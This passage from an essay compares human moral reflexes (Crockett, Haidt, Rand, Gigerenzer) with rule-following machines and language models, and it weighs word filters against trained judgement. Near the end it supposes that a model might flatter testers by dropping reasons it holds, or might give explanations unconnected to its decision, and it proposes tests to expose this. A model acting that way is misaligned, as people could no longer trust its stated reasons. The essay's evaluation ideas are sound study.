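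Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, called Pavlovian after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. It makes people approach good things and hold back when something bad seems likely. People learn which things predict good or bad outcomes, but the tendencies to approach and hold back are fixed, like reflexes. On this account, the brain decides what to do by adding up "votes" from all three systems.

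Crockett compares pushing a man off a footbridge with flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. In both cases, his body stops the trolley and saves five people. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and V is the sum of the votes for acting. The usual formula makes the chance of acting

1/(1 + e⁻ⱽ)

With invented numbers, the votes might be as follows.

| | Model-based | Model-free | Pavlovian | Total (V) | Chance of acting |
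|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | +4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Open the trapdoor | +4 | 0 | −3 | +1 | 73% |

The model-based system gives both actions the same score because they have the same outcome. The model-free system assigns a negative value only to pushing, because pushing people has led to tears and punishment in the past, while flipping switches hasn't.

Adding votes does not easily explain why some prohibitions feel absolute. If saving five lives counts for +4, saving 50 should far outweigh the other votes, yet many people would still refuse to push. Cushman (2015) finds this feeling of constraint puzzling, because people seem to use much the same mechanisms for moral decisions as for ordinary ones.

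Crockett also tries to explain why people think it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. When we think through the results of an action, we may reflexively stop at the first bad one and give less weight to whatever lies beyond it. Suppose this halves the weight of the bad result and everything that depends on it. If the man is standing on a side track, his death doesn't help save the five, so diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If his body has to stop the trolley, the five survive only because he dies, so opening the trapdoor is worth only (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

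This might explain why people distinguish means from side effects, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to. Many philosophers argue for the distinction, and their arguments could be sound even if most people draw it by reflex.

The account also shows how much a human reflex depends on the rest of the mind. A person has to understand that the man's body would stop the trolley before the reflex against using him as a means can occur. Crockett attributes this understanding to the model-based system, which turns a story into a description of actions and their outcomes. The dispenser has no such system, since people and other machines do all the interpreting before the signal arrives.

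### Condemning without a reason

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that moral judgements are gut reactions. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he describes Julie and Mark, a fictional adult brother and sister who have consensual sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. When someone reminds them that the story rules out the harms they mention, many say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know it is. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

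The original study, from 2000, involved about 30 American students, and the researchers never published it in a journal. At first 20 per cent of the students said the siblings had done nothing wrong. After an interviewer challenged their reasons, this rose to 32 per cent, while the other 68 per cent still disapproved.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most of these people had good reasons and didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that sex wouldn't damage the siblings' relationship averaged about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

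They then interviewed 28 other students. Twenty-one disapproved of what the siblings had done, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, but all 21 still believed that somebody would suffer. Many later said they had dropped their reasons because they felt pressured to, or because they thought the interviewer wanted them to assume there was no harm.

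In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still said that the siblings' behaviour wasn't OK. In interviews, one said he had only been describing what society thinks, and two changed one of their answers to remove the contradiction. This left one of the 53 students dumbfounded in Haidt's sense.

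Other researchers think this goes too far. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) used four stories and found that people admitted to having no reasons 17 per cent of the time in interviews and 16 to 20 per cent of the time in a computer task. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Royzman's criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent, so using them often meant crediting people with reasons that weren't behind their judgements. Some dumbfounding remained under criteria with a false exclusion rate below 10 per cent.

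A minority of people probably condemn some things without having a reason ready. McHugh and colleagues think this happens when we learn to treat something as wrong by habit, especially if it is a taboo that people rarely discuss. In their example, a colleague named Sam passes on a secret, and the listener changes the subject and becomes careful about what to tell Sam, without ever thinking "that was wrong". A habit like this can protect other people's secrets for years, and it would be odd to say it had nothing to do with morality just because nobody had put it into words.

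### Quick decisions to cooperate

A more optimistic claim is that people's first impulse is to cooperate. Researchers usually test this with a public goods game. Suppose four players have £1 each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and shares it equally. A player who puts in £1 gets only 50p of it back, but each of the other three gains 50p. In 2012 David Rand and colleagues reported that people who had to decide quickly contributed more.

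Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports a series of experiments that found no such effect. Rand's own group had also found that the effect shrank and eventually disappeared among American workers on Mechanical Turk, where many researchers recruit participants. By 2013, the typical worker there reported having played ten public goods games. Experience may have changed their intuitions, as it would change model-free values, but it is equally possible that the original effect was smaller than it looked.

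According to *Is intuition really cooperative?*, groups independent of Rand's ran 12 of the 27 studies in one review of time limits, and none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. That paper presents its own experiment as the first independent evidence for the effect. The effect may also depend on how researchers describe the game. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* followed up an experiment in which time pressure had increased cooperation only when the instructions presented the game as a competition.

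Quick responses probably aren't reliably kinder than slow ones. An automatic response may be generous or selfish, depending on what was learned through experience, much as memoryless robots evolved to be helpful or unhelpful depending on selection.

### Simple rules in the right setting

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends fast moral responses without assuming they are kind. He argues that much of our moral conduct comes from simple rules of thumb, such as doing what our peers do or leaving a default as it is, and that their results depend on where people use them. For example, leaving the default alone will save lives in a country that treats everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, but the same habit will lead to deaths where people have to opt in.

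Simple rules can also be better than careful thought when the results of an action are hard to predict. Crockett similarly argues that searching through possible results works well for the human brain when there are few of them, but becomes impossible when each leads to many more. Firm rules can then "help to keep us out of trouble".

This is a good defence of using simple rules, but it leaves open whose ethics the rules express. The organ donor who never looked at the form resembles the dispenser, because the donor does something useful but the people who designed the form did most of the moral thinking.

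### Reflexes that an agent can revise

Unlike the dispenser, people can notice that a reflex is misleading, try to change it, or decide that they are glad to have it. The philosopher Peter Railton emphasises that human intuitions come from learning and belong to agents who can reflect on them.

Crockett describes one way this could work. People can retrain their model-free values by using model-based thinking to imagine what would happen. Suppose a nurse is reluctant to give a dying patient a large dose of morphine because she has learned to associate large doses with danger. If a doctor explains why this dose is appropriate and she pictures the patient's relief a few times, her reluctance may fade. The dispenser can't revise its allergy rule this way, even if the patient outgrew the allergy years ago.

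The experiment with pretend attacks supports part of Railton's reply. People's bodies reacted strongly even though they knew the gun didn't work, so knowledge doesn't automatically switch off a reflex. But only one person refused to do any of the attacks. The others could go ahead despite their reaction because they understood nobody would get hurt.

Reflection itself depends partly on reflexes. Cushman cites evidence that model-free mechanisms help control which thoughts enter and leave working memory. A poker player may keep "hide your feelings" in mind during the game and drop it over drinks afterwards, without deciding to do either. Some of our automatic responses therefore influence which others we question.

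The dispenser's designers can revise and endorse its rules, which is why its refusal rule can express respect for consent. The nurse, however, has both the reflex and the judgement that endorses it. Having both in one agent matters to whether she deserves credit for an action, but it may not be necessary for every kind of ethical content.

Suppose a retired nurse has advanced dementia and can no longer explain or question what she does, but still pulls a blanket over anyone she sees shivering. Few people would say her response is no longer connected to kindness. That connection comes partly from the history of the response, as it does for a designed rule. But she may also still feel concern for the person who is cold, while the dispenser feels nothing.

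### Whether a language model is a reflex agent

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare AI systems that learn by the model-free method to people's fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1. These agents react to their surroundings without predicting anything, yet Ashton and Franklin think the agents show a corresponding kind of intentionality. The comparison is reasonable as a description of how the agents choose. But human System 1 works alongside slower thinking that can correct it, and a purely model-free agent has no slower thinking, so what is true of our fast responses may not be true of the agent's.

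A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is harder to classify. It produces text a small piece at a time. Given the pieces x₁, …, xₜ, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece:

P(next piece) = g(x₁, …, xₜ)

The program uses these probabilities to pick a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The function g depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, so g stays the same unless the developers change the weights.

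Whether a language model is a simple reflex agent with a random element depends on what we count as the percept. If the percept is all the text the model has received and produced so far, its choice depends only on the present percept. But if the percept is the user's latest message, the model isn't memoryless, because it can respond to the same message in different ways depending on what came earlier.

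The second description is more useful for ethics. Suppose a patient tells a care home's chatbot in the morning, "If I miss a dose today, please don't tell my daughter." That evening, the daughter uses the same conversation to ask whether her mother has taken her pills. The request is still in the text, so the chatbot can respect it, whereas a memoryless agent couldn't. If the daughter starts a new conversation and nobody has saved the request, the chatbot is in the same position as the dispenser without a "tell the family" bit.

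A language model can also write notes for itself. If it works through a problem in writing before it answers, each step becomes part of its later input. These notes work like the cart's external bit, though a page of reasoning can hold far more information.

A language model is also neither minimal nor a lookup table that someone filled in. If a model reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a table with a row for every text of 1,000 tokens would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with about 4,700 digits. No training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of those texts, so the weights must encode some way of handling texts that were not in it. The fact that the weights are fixed doesn't settle whether this amounts to understanding, since a person with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, may still be able to think carefully about a moral problem put to her.

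### Filters and trained judgement

One way companies can restrict a language model is to put a filter around it that blocks any message with a certain feature, in the simplest case a word. If the care home's filter blocks every message that contains "overdose", it will stop someone who wants to hide an overdose, but also a nurse who needs to know how to treat one. It will miss a dangerous request that uses other words.

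A filter of this kind is a reflex agent, and its guarantee is as narrow as the dispenser's. It can block every message containing that word, but it can't ensure that the chatbot will never help anyone hurt a patient. Some filters are instead trained classifiers that process the whole message, which make fewer crude mistakes, but nobody can check them by reading a short list.

The alternative is to train the model to judge each request. Which is better depends on how accurate its judgement is and how bad the mistakes are. Suppose 95 per cent of messages about overdoses are harmless, and that answering one of the others is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Blocking everything does an average harm of 0.95, while answering everything does an average harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the model misjudges a fraction e of both kinds of message, the average harm is

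0.95e + 5e = 5.95e

The model does better than a filter that blocks everything if its error rate, e, is below about 16 per cent. But if answering a dangerous message is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the model must make fewer than about one mistake in 500 to do better than the filter. Fixed limits therefore make most sense where a single mistake would be catastrophic, even if they look foolish in some cases.

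Developers now combine rules and judgement. Anthropic's published constitution relies mainly on its models' judgement but keeps a few absolute limits. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, so the models have to interpret the rules.

An absolute limit on a language model is also not quite a reflex. "Never help anyone build a weapon that could kill thousands" allows no exceptions, but the model has to work out whether answering a chemistry question would help someone build one. In this respect the limit is closer to "Do not harm the patient" than to the allergy rule.

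It also matters how an absolute limit fits with the rest of the agent. A nurse who would never poison a patient doesn't usually weigh the idea and reject it. If someone offers her a clever argument for doing it, she may suspect a trick even if she can't find the flaw. Her refusal is fixed, but she can explain why a fixed response is good here. A language model that could give the same explanation would resemble her more than a filter does, provided the explanation was connected to how the model behaved.

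### Telling understanding from a right answer

A correct refusal doesn't show which kind of system produced it. The care home's word filter and a model that understood the danger would both refuse to help someone hide an overdose. So might a model that had learned to refuse messages similar to those its trainers had labelled dangerous.

The rat experiment suggests a way to tell these apart. The experimenters kept the lever the same and changed what the food was worth to the rat. With a language model, we could keep most of a message the same and change the fact that makes an action wrong. For example, if the model's answer condemns a stabbing, we could add that the knife is rubber and both people are actors in a play. If the new answer still condemns the stabbing, the model is probably responding to the description of the action. We could also describe a harmful act in ordinary words, such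 as signing a form that will send a prisoner to a torturer, and check whether the model's answer identifies the harm.

The cases would have to be new, because a language model may have read thousands of discussions of trolleys and stage knives and could repeat the right answers to those without being able to handle anything else. Even new cases might not be enough if they closely resembled ones it had seen.

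Researchers should also avoid the mistake that Royzman and colleagues found in the dumbfounding interviews. A model that still condemns an action after being told it causes no harm may be ignoring that information or may have good reason to doubt it. Testers should therefore ask what the model expects to happen as well as whether it thinks the action is wrong. They should still interpret the answers carefully, because the students gave up reasons they still believed when they thought the interviewer wanted them to, and a model trained to please its users might do the same.

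A model can produce a sensible explanation that played no part in its decision, so asking for its reasons isn't enough. A better check is to change the circumstance it cites. If a model won't tell a daughter about her mother's missed dose and gives the mother's request for secrecy as its reason, we can repeat the conversation without that request. If the model gives the same answer but now cites a different reason, it probably wasn't acting on the request the first time.
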